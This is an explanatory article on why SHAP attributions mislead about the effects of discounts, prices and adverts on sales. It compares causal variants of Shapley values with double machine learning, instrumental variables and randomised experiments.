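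Averaging the SHAP values of the ten models improved the direction scores but did not eliminate the worst results. Averaging the values, or finding that the models agree, would not reveal a missing confounder either. Fifty accurate models trained on the hidden-demand data would all forecast lower sales with a discount.

### A subscription business with two hidden variables

Dillon and colleagues simulated a subscription business in which an XGBoost model predicts whether each of 10,000 customers will renew. The model has eight features: the discount offered, advertising spend per customer, monthly usage, time since the last product upgrade, bugs reported, interactions with the customer, sales calls, and the state of the regional economy. How much the customer needs the product and how many bugs the customer encountered are also important causes of renewal, but the data omit them.

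To find a feature's true effect, the program sets it to one value for every simulated customer, recalculates everything that depends on it, and records the average renewal rate, then repeats this for other values. In the earlier notation, this gives E[renewal | do(feature)], the total effect of setting the feature. Dillon and colleagues drew these results over the SHAP dependence plots.

| Feature | SHAP dependence plot | True effect on renewal | Reason for the match or mismatch |
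|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | Falls | Small increase | Customers with little need for the product get larger discounts |
| Ad spend | Rises | None | Ad spend follows usage and recent upgrades |
| Bugs reported | Rises | None | Customers who need the product report more bugs |
| Economy | Rises | Increase of similar size | The economy varies independently of the other causes |
| Sales calls | Rises too little | Larger increase | The model gives much of the credit to interactions |

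The importance ranking is no better as a guide to action. Its top three features are the discount, ad spend and bugs reported. The last two have no effect on renewals, and the discount's plot slopes in the opposite direction to its true effect.

Dillon and colleagues chose the simulated relationships to illustrate these errors, so three misleading plots out of five is not an estimate of how often such errors occur in practice. The simulation is more useful for seeing how each error arises, because the published code gives the size of every effect.

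In that code, need for the product has a standard deviation of about 1. Raising it by 1 increases an even chance of renewal to about 78%. It also lowers the average discount that salespeople offer, from 25% at a need of 0 to 19% at a need of 1. The discount itself has little effect on renewal, since going from no discount to the maximum of 50% would raise an even chance to only about 54%. A low discount is therefore mainly a sign of high need, and the model uses it that way.

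The same hidden need explains why the plot for bugs reported rises. A customer who needs the product is more likely both to report bugs they encounter and to renew. Heavy users also encounter more bugs. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect and encountering one slightly reduces the chance of renewal, so introducing more bugs would lower renewals.

Ad spend is misleading for another reason, since the table contains both of its confounders, monthly usage and time since the last product upgrade. The business spends more on advertising to active customers and to those whose renewal comes soon after an upgrade. The code computes ad spend by multiplying monthly usage, a fraction between 0 and 1, by a random factor between 0.90 and 0.99, then adding 1 if the upgrade was less than two units of time ago and another 1 if it was less than one. A single test for ad spend above 1 therefore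 identifies exactly the customers with recent upgrades, and below that level ad spend almost equals usage. Using this one column gives the model much of the information in two others, which suits a fitting procedure that favors simple models.

Of the five features, the economy is the only one for which SHAP matches the known effect. Nothing else in the simulation influences the economy, and its information about renewals does not overlap with that of any other column. Its true effect is also fairly large, since moving from the worst economy to the best raises a 50% chance of renewal to about 67%.

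Sales calls are also random, so they have no confounders, but they work partly through other variables. For a customer with a 50% chance of renewing, one extra call raises that chance by about 7 percentage points. Only about 1 point comes directly from the call, while 2 to 3 come from the additional interaction and about 3 from an increase in the customer's need. When the model includes interactions, it attributes much of the calls' effect to the interactions column.

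Dillon and colleagues then fitted a model with sales calls as its only feature, and the new model's plot was closer to the true effect. They attribute the improvement to removing interactions. Removing the other six columns may have helped too, because need influences the discount, usage and bug reports, and these columns can absorb some of the effect of sales calls that passes through need.

Checking the plots for plausibility would have caught only some of these errors. The analysts in the imagined example notice the plots for discounts and bugs because they are surprising, and colleagues in the business then explain what happened. But the plot for ad spend looks sensible, and Dillon and colleagues point out that the company could easily have increased its advertising and discovered the mistake only when renewals failed to rise.

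SHAP usually gave the right direction in the 81 simulated datasets, where the models had every cause available. The model of the subscription data lacks one strong confounder, and two of its most important features have slopes that would mislead a manager. A retailer's data is more like the subscription data whenever merchants act on expectations of demand that nobody records.

### What double machine learning recovered

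Dillon and colleagues also tried to estimate two of the effects with double machine learning, which removes what the other measured columns predict from both a feature and the outcome, then compares what is left. For ad spend, they controlled for all seven other features and found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). This corrects the causal reading of the SHAP plot, since the true effect is zero.

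A high p-value shows that the data are compatible with no effect, but it does not prove that there is none. These data also contain little information about the effect of advertising, because once usage and the time since the upgrade are known, ad spend varies only through the random factor between 0.90 and 0.99. To rule out a modest effect, a company would want much more independent variation in ad spend.

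An analyst using the method has to decide which columns to control for, and SHAP's clustered bar chart can help find candidates. In the simulation, the chart shows that usage and the time since the upgrade are the columns most redundant with ad spend, and both are direct confounders of ad spend, the only two it has. But the chart cannot distinguish a confounder from a mediator. For example, interactions are highly redundant with sales calls, but controlling for them would hide part of the effect of a call.

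Dillon and colleagues generally consider it safer to control for a column when in doubt. They reason that an unnecessary control tends to hide or split an effect, while a missing one tends to make a nonexistent effect appear. The street-festival example is an exception, because controlling for the number of visitors made a helpful advert appear to reduce sales.

Double machine learning estimated a large negative effect for the discount, although the true effect is small and positive. This error can't be seen in the clustered bar chart, because the discount looks fairly independent of the other columns. The researchers controlled for all seven of those columns, but none of them contained the confounder that mattered, the customer's need for the product.

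## Shapley values that use a causal graph

An analyst who draws a causal graph to choose controls can also use it in the Shapley calculation. Some researchers use the graph to restrict the order in which features are added, some use it to fill in the values of unknown features, and others assign credit to the graph's arrows instead of its variables.

Suppose the advert that raises a shop's visitors from 50 to 60 runs on half the days, and the model is f = 2 × visitors. The baseline is then 110 units, and the forecast for an advert day is 120. Marginal SHAP gives the visitor column all 10 units of the difference, although the advert adds 20 units to a day's sales.

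### Causes before effects

Ordinary Shapley values average over every order in which the features could arrive. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, allow a different weight w(π) for each order π:

φᵢ = Σ w(π) × [ v(i and the features before it) − v(the features before it) ]

The weights on the feature orders add up to 1. An analyst who knows that one feature influences another gives zero weight to every order in which the effect comes before the cause. The worth v is the same as in conditional SHAP values.

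On an advert day, the only permitted order is to add the advert first and visitors second. Learning about the advert raises the average forecast from 110 to 120, and then learning the number of visitors doesn't change it. The advert's Shapley value is therefore 10 and the visitors' value is 0. On a day without an advert, the advert's value is −10, so its dependence plot rises by 20, from −10 to 10, which is the advert's full effect.

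Asymmetric Shapley values drop the symmetry axiom and keep the other three. They can be used even when causal knowledge is very incomplete. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, and required only that age, sex, race and native country come before the other eight features in the ordering. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley score but the largest asymmetric score of any feature, because it carries information about marital status, occupation and working hours.

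Reversing the order shows whether a feature still matters once the features it affects are known. In simulated college admissions, the researchers added the applicant's department before gender. Gender's value was practically zero when gender affected admission only through the choice of department, but clearly above zero when men also benefited from referrals that the data did not record. In the sales model, the reversed order would give the advert a value of 0, because the advert does not change the prediction once the visitor count is known.

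### Setting features instead of observing them

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orders and change the worth of a coalition:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

The program sets the known features to their values and then works through the graph from causes to effects, drawing a value for each unknown feature that is typical given the values of its direct causes. Setting a feature can therefore change its effects but never its causes. In Janzing and colleagues' version of this expression, setting a feature does not change the other inputs.

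On an advert day, setting the advert raises visitors to 60 and the average forecast to 120. Setting visitors to 60 directly also raises the average forecast to 120. Whichever feature is set first is credited with the full increase of 10, and the other with 0, so each gets 5 when averaged over the two orders.

| Method | Advert's value on an advert day | Visitors' value on an advert day | Change in the advert's value between a day without and a day with the advert |
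|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Causal Shapley values | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Only the asymmetric values match the true effect of 20. Causal Shapley values show half of it, because in half the feature orderings the program fixes the number of visitors before it adds the advert.

Heskes and colleagues also split each value into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change in the average forecast when a feature is added and the distribution of the still-unknown features stays the same. The indirect part is the further change when that distribution is updated to reflect the added feature's effect. The advert's 5 units are entirely indirect, and the visitors' 5 are entirely direct. This split correctly shows that the advert affects the forecast only through visitors, although the sizes are still halved.

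Conditional SHAP values would also be 5 and 5 here. The difference appears when the same records have another explanation. Each cell below gives the advert's value and then the visitors' value on an advert day:

| Why adverts and visitors go together | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverts bring in visitors | 0, 10 | 5, 5 | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |
| Busy days prompt the shop to advertise | 0, 10 | 5, 5 | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |
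| Festivals cause both | 0, 10 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0, 10 |

Bucur's *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values* presents the general version of this comparison. The advert has no effect in the last two rows, and causal Shapley values correctly assign it zero. But the sales table is identical in all three rows, so the analyst has to supply the causal explanation.

The method of Heskes and colleagues works without a complete causal graph. The analyst sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and states whether the features in each group are correlated because of a shared cause or because they influence one another. *shapr* (2025) describes R and Python software that computes both asymmetric and causal Shapley values from this kind of input.

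Like conditional values, both kinds usually take longer to compute than marginal ones. But *Beyond Shapley* (2026) proves that for decision trees and data in which all the features are independent once one common cause is known, asymmetric values can be computed efficiently even though ordinary conditional ones cannot.

Heskes and colleagues tested their method on an XGBoost model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., placing season before weather in the causal order. They compared a day in October 2012, for which the model forecast 6,117 rentals, with one in December, for which it forecast 6,241. Both days were about 13°C, which is cool for October and warm for December. Marginal values nevertheless explained the two forecasts in almost the same way, mostly by temperature. Asymmetric values gave most of the credit to season. Causal values gave credit to both season and temperature, and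 distinguished the two days. The researchers consider this the most natural explanation, but nobody knows the right division of credit, and they suggest user studies to find out what people need.

Causal values are also less sensitive to mistakes in the graph. In the first juice example, discounts and weekends were independent, and on a discounted weekend the SHAP values were 17.5 for the discount and 27.5 for the weekend. Suppose the analyst wrongly draws an arrow from the weekend to the discount. The weekend must now be added first, so the asymmetric values become 20 for the discount and 25 for the weekend. The causal values stay the same, because setting the weekend does not change how often discounts occur in the data.

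### Credit for the arrows

In *Shapley Flow*, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) object that a feature's causal Shapley value can shrink just because the table also includes features it affects. Suppose the shop also counts the visitors who reach the juice aisle, and the model uses only that count. The advert, the visitors and the aisle count would then get 3.3 units each, and the advert's plot would rise by 6.7 instead of 10, even though nothing about the advert has changed.

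Shapley Flow avoids this by giving credit to the arrows in the causal graph. It needs a complete graph of the features, with the forecast at the end. While an arrow is off, the variable it points to uses the source's value from the background row. The program switches the arrows on in many different orders and credits each change in the forecast to every arrow along the route that produced it.

On an advert day, the arrow from the advert to visitors carries 10 units, and so does the arrow from visitors to the forecast. These are the same 10 units, so they should not be added together. A feature's importance is the sum of the units on its outgoing arrows. The advert's importance is therefore 10 on advert days and −10 on other days, a difference of 20, regardless of how many columns lie between the advert and the forecast.

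Wang and colleagues tested Shapley Flow on linear models, where they could calculate each feature's direct and indirect effects exactly. On 1,000 test rows from a health survey, Shapley Flow made no errors. Marginal SHAP had no error for direct effects but an average error of 0.8 for indirect ones, while asymmetric Shapley values had average errors of 1.5 for direct effects and 0.6 for indirect ones. A method that gives each feature one number cannot match two different effects, so the other methods were bound to fail part of this test. The correct answers also came from a causal graph that the researchers describe as oversimplified. The test shows that Shapley Flow follows a given graph correctly, which is useful only if the graph is right.

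*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raises two further objections. The first is that, under asymmetric values, a cause that must arrive first gets no credit for what it produces jointly with its effects. In the juice example with the mistaken arrow, the discount got all 5 cartons of the interaction. The second is that Shapley Flow gives no separate credit to the part of a feature that its measured causes do not explain, such as visitors who come because of the weather. Wang and colleagues had dealt with this in their experiments by adding a separate source of variation for every feature, so the second objection applies mainly to graphs without such sources. Sun and colleagues propose treating each arrow as a player in the Shapley game. Their stated goal is to explain individual predictions, not to estimate causal effects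 in a population.

### Learning the graph from data

In *Causal SHAP*, Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to spare the analyst from drawing the graph. They use the PC algorithm, which starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes the link between any two that are independent once some of the others are held fixed. The algorithm can identify some colliders from the pattern of independence, which shows the direction of some arrows. A second algorithm uses regressions to estimate the strength of each arrow.

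The remaining arrows can matter a lot. Suppose visitor numbers also vary a little for unrelated reasons. Both "adverts bring in visitors" and "busy days prompt adverts" imply that adverts and sales are independent once the number of visitors is fixed, so the PC algorithm cannot distinguish them, even with unlimited data. But the advert adds 20 units in the first case and none in the second. Ng and colleagues use mean effects when several graphs fit, and an average of 20 and 0 would be wrong in both shops.

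This method starts from the same worth as causal Shapley values. It then multiplies each feature's Shapley value by that feature's share of the estimated total effects on the outcome, and rescales the results so that they add up to the forecast minus the baseline. With the correct graph, the advert would get 9.1 units and visitors 0.9. But if the shop recorded visitors in tens, each would get 5, because one unit of the visitor column would have ten times the effect. Analysts would have to put the columns on a common scale to avoid this.

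In a simulation, smoking and stress both raised lung-cancer risk and coffee drinking, while coffee had no effect on cancer. Causal SHAP gave coffee a value of 0, while Kernel SHAP gave it 1.95. Causal SHAP gave smoking 5.35 and stress 0.26, close to the reference values of 5.22 and 0.25. But the reference values are SHAP values from a model without the coffee column, so they do not measure the effects of smoking or stress on cancer risk. The paper's error figures are labelled root mean squared errors but are sums of squared errors. Converting them gives about 0.09 for Causal SHAP and 0.90 for the next best method, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

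The results on real data are much weaker. The researchers added features to a model in order of importance and measured how well it separated patients from other people, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 and conditional SHAP scored 0.8589. For colorectal cancer, Causal SHAP scored 0.6271 and Kernel SHAP scored 0.6263. The scores varied by about 0.02 between runs, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Ranking predictive features highly also raises the score, whether or not those features cause the disease.

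The PC algorithm assumes that no hidden variable influences two of the measured ones. Sales data often break this assumption, as in the hidden-demand example. Ng and colleagues plan to use an algorithm that allows for hidden variables, but it may have to leave more of the graph undecided.

### Associations that known features create

Breakfast seemed to protect against diabetes in Martin and Haufe's simulation because the calculation treated blood glucose, a collider, as known. Their method, cc-Shapley, removes such associations by setting the other features instead of observing them. The contribution of feature j to a coalition S is

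E[Y | xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

Here Y is the actual outcome, so the method does not explain a particular model. It still only observes the feature under study, so a symptom such as high glucose can count as evidence of a disease. Because the method treats that feature differently from the rest, the values need not add up to a forecast minus a baseline.

Martin and Haufe simulated 3,000 linear systems with eight features each and measured how a feature's coefficient changed when they took a second feature into account. If the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient a lot, while setting it had almost no effect. They used an algorithm to learn the causal graphs from the data, but they had simulated the linear relationships and non-normal noise that the algorithm needs. In another simulation, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look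 protective against diabetes, and cc-Shapley reversed the sign.

The street-festival example, in which the shop randomised its adverts, allows a comparison with the other methods.

| Method | Change in the advert's value when there is an advert |
|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | −20 |
| Causal Shapley values | −5 |
| cc-Shapley | +5 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | +10 |
| True effect on sales | +10 |

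Causal Shapley values still have the wrong sign because the model gives adverts a coefficient of −20. cc-Shapley has the right sign but averages the full effect with zero, because adverts add nothing once someone has set the number of visitors. Asymmetric values are exactly right because the advert comes first and randomisation rules out confounding. But comparing average sales on days with and without adverts would give the same answer, 10 cartons, without any SHAP calculation.

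cc-Shapley is also expensive, since it needs two fitted models for every combination of a feature and a coalition. Martin and Haufe assume a known graph without hidden confounders, and acknowledge that obtaining a valid graph often requires expert knowledge.

### Forecasts, sales and hidden confounders

In the hidden-demand example, the discount is the model's only feature, so there are no other features to reorder or fill in. Asymmetric and causal Shapley values are therefore the same as ordinary SHAP values, −4 on discount days and 4 on other days, although discounts raise sales. Adding hidden demand to the graph would not help, because both methods average the model's forecasts, which are lower with a discount than without one.

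A method called do-Shapley replaces the forecast with the actual outcome:

v(S) = E[ sales | do(X_S = x_S) ]

*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) first checks whether the graph and data determine the answer for each coalition, then fits one causal model to the data and uses it for all of them. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) prove in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* that checking the features one at a time is enough, so 42 features need 42 checks instead of more than four trillion. In the hidden-demand example, the check would fail and show the manager that the graph and data can't determine the answer, which is more useful than a precise but misleading −4.

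Even when the check succeeds, do-Shapley gives the advert and visitors 5 units each, just as causal Shapley values do. An earlier step in the calculation gives the advert's full effect of 20 units, which is the difference between average sales when the advert is set to run every day (120) and when it is set never to run (100). An analyst who can compute do-Shapley values therefore already has the number the manager wants, and dividing it among the features only makes it harder to see.

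Wang and colleagues defend the use of uncertain graphs because, they say, other SHAP methods also make causal assumptions but leave them unstated. Marginal SHAP, for example, amounts to assuming that no feature influences another. This is a good reason to prefer an explicit graph when explaining how a forecast depends on earlier decisions, but a much weaker reason to trust the result as an estimate of sales, since an explicit graph can still be wrong. Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal information would cancel the benefits of their method, and recommend having an expert check that information.

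### Questions that suit these methods

If the features have a clear order in time, an analyst can use asymmetric Shapley values to credit a forecast to the decisions behind it. To see through which columns a decision affects the forecast, the analyst can use Shapley Flow or split the Shapley values into direct and indirect parts.

Ordering the features can also show how much accuracy later information adds. Frye and colleagues trained separate models on increasingly long stretches of brain recordings and found that running totals of the asymmetric values closely matched the models' accuracies. A retailer could similarly put the features it knows when it buys stock ahead of competitors' prices, which it learns later, and estimate how much accuracy those prices add without retraining the model.

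Explaining a single event may require another approach. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, describe a bank that rejects every woman and checks credit scores only for men. SHAP tends to attribute one woman's rejection partly to her gender and partly to her poor credit, although the bank never checked her credit. Their alternative holds some variables at the values they had while changing others, but it requires a fitted causal model of the whole process. To use it to explain why one promotion failed, a retailer would need such a model of its shops.

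Marginal SHAP is still the better choice for finding a leaking column. If loyalty points issued during the day were in the sales table, a model could rely on them heavily even though they are a result of sales. Causal SHAP would give them a value of zero if its graph had no path from points to sales, and the analyst would miss the leak.

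## Estimating what a price, discount or advert does to sales

A retailer can often find out what a discount does by offering it at random. The shop that chose its advert days by tossing a coin got the right answer, 10 cartons, by simple subtraction. When a random test is too slow or expensive, analysts have to estimate the effect from past sales. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how well they know how managers set prices and chose where to advertise.

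### Tests by shop, region, customer or day

Whether a retailer randomises shops, regions or customers depends on who sees the offer. A shelf price applies to everyone in the shop, so the retailer randomises shops. A radio advert covers a whole region, so the retailer randomises regions. Emailed coupons and online adverts can go to individual customers, so the retailer can randomise customers. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (2025) describes trials in which Amazon compares the behaviour of shoppers who can see a campaign's adverts with that of a holdout group who cannot.

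Ordinary differences between shops can easily hide a small effect. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly this many shops:

n = 16 × (standard deviation / effect)²

If juice sales vary between shops with a standard deviation of 25% of the average, detecting a 5% increase takes 400 shops per group, and detecting a 10% increase takes 100. Comparing each shop with its own earlier sales removes the effect of lasting differences between shops, such as size. If this removes 80% of the variance, 80 shops per group are enough to detect the 5% increase.

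Even huge experiments can be too noisy to detect an advert's effect. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022, *Close Enough?*) analysed 663 advertising experiments on Facebook. The median experiment had about 7.3 million users over 30 days. For a quarter of the outcomes measured, the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting a 10% increase.

Customers who move between the groups can also make the discount's effect look larger than it is. Suppose a discount adds 30 cartons at a test shop, but 10 of them go to people who would otherwise have bought juice at a nearby control shop. The control shop then sells 10 fewer, and the comparison shows a gain of 40. If the chain discounted everywhere, each shop would gain only 20. Randomising whole towns instead of shops reduces this error but leaves fewer units to compare.

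A chain with few shops can test prices by alternating them over time in the same shop, which is called a switchback test. Some shoppers stock up during discounts or learn to wait for them, which moves purchases from full-price days to discount days and makes the test overstate the effect of a permanent cut. *Switchback Price Experiments with Forward-Looking Demand* (2024) proposes using three prices instead of two to correct for waiting. In its simulations, the corrected estimates could still be somewhat biased and could be noisier than those from a simple comparison.

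Tests also cost money, because the retailer gives up margin on discounts that don't work and sales from adverts it withholds. Gordon and colleagues mention that advertisers may face internal pressure to skip the control group so that a campaign reaches more people. *Estimating Causal Effects with Observational Data* (2025), a guide for applied economists, adds that some participants don't follow their assignment and that results from a narrow setting may not apply elsewhere. It also warns that only the randomised variable can be interpreted causally. A discount test that finds larger gains in wealthy areas therefore doesn't show that wealth causes the difference.

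### Double machine learning

*Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016) set out a way to estimate effects from past data while using flexible models, such as boosted trees, to account for confounders. In its simplest form, as Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, explain, the method assumes that

sales = θD + g(X) + noise

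Here D is the discount, X is the set of measured confounders, and g can be a function of any shape. The number to estimate is θ, the change in sales for each unit of D. The analyst trains one model, r(X), to predict the discount from the confounders, and another, ℓ(X), to predict sales from the same confounders without the discount. What each model fails to predict is called a residual. The estimate is the slope of a regression of the sales residuals on the discount residuals:

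θ = Σ (D − r(X)) × (sales − ℓ(X)) / Σ (D − r(X))²

The hidden-demand example shows how this works once the table has a column for demand, Q. Discounts run on 80% of low-demand days and 20% of high-demand days, so r is 0.8 and 0.2 respectively. Average sales are 108 cartons on low-demand days and 132 on high-demand days.

| Kind of day | Discount residual | Sales residual |
|---|---|---|
| Low demand, full price | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | 100 − 108 = −8 |
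| Low demand, discount | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 110 − 108 = 2 |
| High demand, full price | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 | 130 − 132 = −2 |
| High demand, discount | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 140 − 132 = 8 |

On every kind of day the sales residual is 10 times the discount residual, so θ is 10 cartons, the true effect.

A forecasting model with columns for Q and the discount could also estimate the discount's effect as 10, but in the earlier example its estimate fell to 4 when regularisation shrank its response to Q by a third. Double machine learning is less sensitive to this shrinkage. If only the sales model understates the gap between low-demand and high-demand days by a third, θ is still 10, because the discount residuals are unrelated to demand. If both models understate their gaps by a third, θ falls to about 7. The bias from the confounder depends on the product of the two models' errors, so it shrinks quickly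 as the models improve.

Flexible models cause another error by memorising their training rows. The residuals for those rows are then too small and partly reflect what the model memorised. Cross-fitting avoids this by computing every residual with models that never saw the row:

1. Divide the rows into, say, five parts, keeping all the rows for one shop or product together.
2. Train both models on four of the parts.
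3. Compute the residuals for the fifth part.
4. Repeat until every part has had its turn, then run the regression on all the residuals.

Ahrens and colleagues show how much cross-fitting can matter in a simulation with a true effect of zero. Boosted trees without it gave an average estimate of 0.37, and none of the 1,000 confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, contained zero. With it, the average was −0.02 and 96% of the intervals contained zero. (The simulation used instrumental variables, a method explained below, but memorising does similar harm in both.)

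Cross-fitting does not correct for a confounder that is missing from the table. The method assumes that, among days with the same X, the manager's choice of whether to discount was unrelated to how much the shop would have sold anyway. No calculation on the table can confirm this assumption. The discount must also vary among days with the same X, or the denominator in the formula will be close to zero.

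The number θ may also differ from the average effect a manager wants to know. Suppose a discount adds 20 cartons on weekdays and 40 at weekends, and the data have equal numbers of weekdays and weekend days. If the shop discounts on half of weekdays but only a tenth of weekend days, θ is about 25 instead of 30, because the formula gives more weight to days on which the discount was harder to predict.

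The choice of prediction model can also affect the estimate. Ahrens and colleagues reanalysed a study of pay in an online job market and found that reasonable choices led to substantially different estimates. An analyst can try several models, compare how well they predict the held-out parts of the data, and report how much θ changes.

### Which features to control for

The set X should contain the confounders and leave out whatever the discount itself influences. For the effect of a juice discount on the day's sales, the choices might be:

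| Column | Control for it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Holidays and local events | Yes | They affect both the manager's decision and sales |
| Sales in the weeks before the decision | Yes | They reflect demand that the manager could see |
| Weather that the manager could not foresee | Optional | It makes sales easier to predict and θ more precise |
| Visitors on the day | No | The discount may have brought them in |
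| Stock left at closing time | No | It depends on the discount and on the day's sales |
| Wholesale cost | Usually not | It moves the price without affecting demand |

Dates are a useful first check, because a value that was already fixed when the manager chose the discount cannot be a result of it. Wholesale cost passes that check, but controlling for it can still make the estimate worse. Dillon and colleagues explain that if X contains every confounder, controlling for an unneeded cause of the feature only makes the estimate less precise. If some confounding remains, controlling for such a cause can also increase the bias, as it did when Hong and colleagues added a product's cost to their forecasting models.

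Greenwell and Schappler recommend choosing the controls from a causal graph, though they concede that analysts often cannot verify the graph. Drawing one may show that the planned method won't work. *CausalProfiler* (2025) describes an imagined marketing team that wants to use double machine learning to estimate how price affects sales. The company sets its price based on competitors' prices, inflation and several other factors that it has no records of. If any of the unrecorded factors also affects demand, controlling for competitors' prices and inflation is not enough.

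### Instruments, comparison shops and cut-offs

An instrumental variable changes the price but has no other connection with sales. Wholesale cost is a common choice. If the shelf price is 20p higher in high-cost weeks and the shop sells 6 fewer cartons, dividing −6 by 0.20 gives an effect of −30 cartons per pound. This method can be used even if managers also adjust prices to demand they have not recorded. *Demand Estimation for Rationally Inattentive Consumers* (2026) uses acquisition costs to help predict the prices of 20 products over 234 weeks, with a separate control for Lent, when demand for these products rises. In its two models, a 1% price increase reduces a product's sales by about 0.5% on average. The method's weakness is its assumption that cost affects sales only through the shop's own price. For example, a poor orange harvest also raises prices at rival shops, which would send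 some of their customers to this one.

Random assignment can be an instrument. In the Facebook experiments, only 77% of the people in the test groups saw the advert. Gordon and colleagues compared the whole test group with the whole control group and, in effect, divided the difference by the share who saw the advert. Comparing the people who saw it with everyone else would have undone the randomisation, because Facebook chooses whom to show it to.

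Difference-in-differences compares the change in sales at shops that changed a price with the change over the same period at shops that did not. If sales rise by 25 cartons at the shops that changed the price and by 15 at the others, the estimated effect is 10 cartons. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the price change. Iyer applied the method to long periods when one store's prices differed, typically by 6% to 10%, from those of other stores in its pricing zone. Sales moved in the opposite direction to price in 63% of the 38 periods with at least three comparison stores. Chance alone would give about 50%, so this is weak evidence about any one price change. The usual standard errors were also far too small. Their median was 0.02, but placebo estimates, which should have been close to zero, had a standard deviation of 0.12.

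Regression discontinuity suits offers with a strict cut-off. If a supermarket sends a coupon to everyone who spent at least £200 last month, customers who spent £199 and £201 are probably very similar, so a jump in this month's spending at £200 is good evidence of the coupon's effect. The jump is weak evidence of the effect on customers who spend £50 or £500. The estimate can also be wrong if customers know the rule, because those keenest to get the coupon will spend a little extra to reach £200.

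### Seller responsiveness at Lowe's

Gupta and Surendran, who work at the American home-improvement chain Lowe's, applied both SHAP and double machine learning to the same dataset, which originally had 64 columns. To simplify the problem, they repeatedly deleted features correlated above 0.3 with another until seven remained: seasonality, underperforming products, inventory, out-of-stock items, negative customer perception, sellers' lack of responsiveness, and stock-market trends.

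They trained three models to predict sales. The explainable boosting model is mostly a sum of separate curves, one for each feature. The errors below are mean absolute errors divided by average sales:

| Model | Training error | Validation error |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 10.6% | 13.5% |
| Random forest | 22.1% | 23.4% |
| Explainable boosting | 21.1% | 23.6% |

The explainable boosting model's SHAP values varied less than those of the other models, and Gupta and Surendran suggest this may be because of its simpler design. A model with few interactions will have less vertical spread in its dependence plots, whether or not its curves match the features' effects on sales.

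Several curves surprised them. They expected sales to fall as the number of underperforming products grew, but the SHAP values rose, levelled off and then fell slightly. The values for out-of-stock items also rose at first, perhaps because high sales empty some shelves. The curve for negative customer perception sloped slightly upward, as described earlier. The shapes were similar in all three models, which were trained on the same records.

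Seller unresponsiveness ranked first in the explainable boosting model, followed by negative perception and underperforming products. SHAP's clustering showed that the top two features overlapped, and that both shared some information with underperforming products and out-of-stock items. Gupta and Surendran used double machine learning because of this overlap. The estimated effect of unresponsiveness changed from positive to negative as they added these other features to the controls.

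No experiment confirmed the expected negative sign. The final controls leave out seasonality, although sellers may well reply more slowly in busy seasons, when sales are high. The controls also could not include the 57 deleted columns. Deleting correlated features makes a SHAP chart easier to read, but a confounder of responsiveness has to be related to responsiveness, so the deletion rule may have removed some of the most important controls for the causal estimate.

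### How estimates have compared with experiments

Online advertising is a good place to check such methods because companies have run many experiments on it. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports large field experiments at eBay, which paid search engines to show its adverts. The returns were a fraction of non-experimental estimates. Adverts on searches for eBay's own brand had no measurable short-term benefit. People who click on search adverts often already intend to buy, so their purchases make the adverts look effective.

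The Facebook experiments allowed a much broader check of double machine learning. Gordon and colleagues set aside the control groups and tried to estimate each campaign's effect from the test groups alone, by comparing people who saw the adverts with people who did not. They had more than 5,000 features, including Facebook's own predictions of how likely each person was to act on an advert. They also tried propensity score matching, which compares people who had about the same estimated chance of seeing the advert. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which adverts increased an action among the people who saw them:

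| Type of outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning came closer to the experimental results than matching did, and in about four out of five cases it came closer than a plain comparison with no controls. But in about three quarters of cases, its estimate still differed from the experiment's by a statistically significant amount. For final steps, the median gap between the two estimates was 57 percentage points. Double machine learning was more accurate for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, but its average error was high for both.

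Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the method. Facebook runs a separate auction each time it decides who sees an advert, using information it doesn't keep. A retailer may know more about its own price decisions than Facebook's records contain about those auctions, so its estimates could be better. But few retailers have close to 5,000 relevant features.

Advertisers without data on individuals often use a marketing-mix model, which relates total sales to spending on each kind of advertising. *Structural Estimation of Marketing Mix Model Parameters from Geo-Experiments* (2026) tested one on simulated data in which each dollar of advertising brought in $4.20. With the usual controls for season and promotions, the model estimated $10.66. Adding the true confounders lowered the estimate only to $8.45. Data from four simulated regional experiments were enough to recover how effective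 the adverts were, how long their effect lasted and how quickly the return on extra spending diminished.

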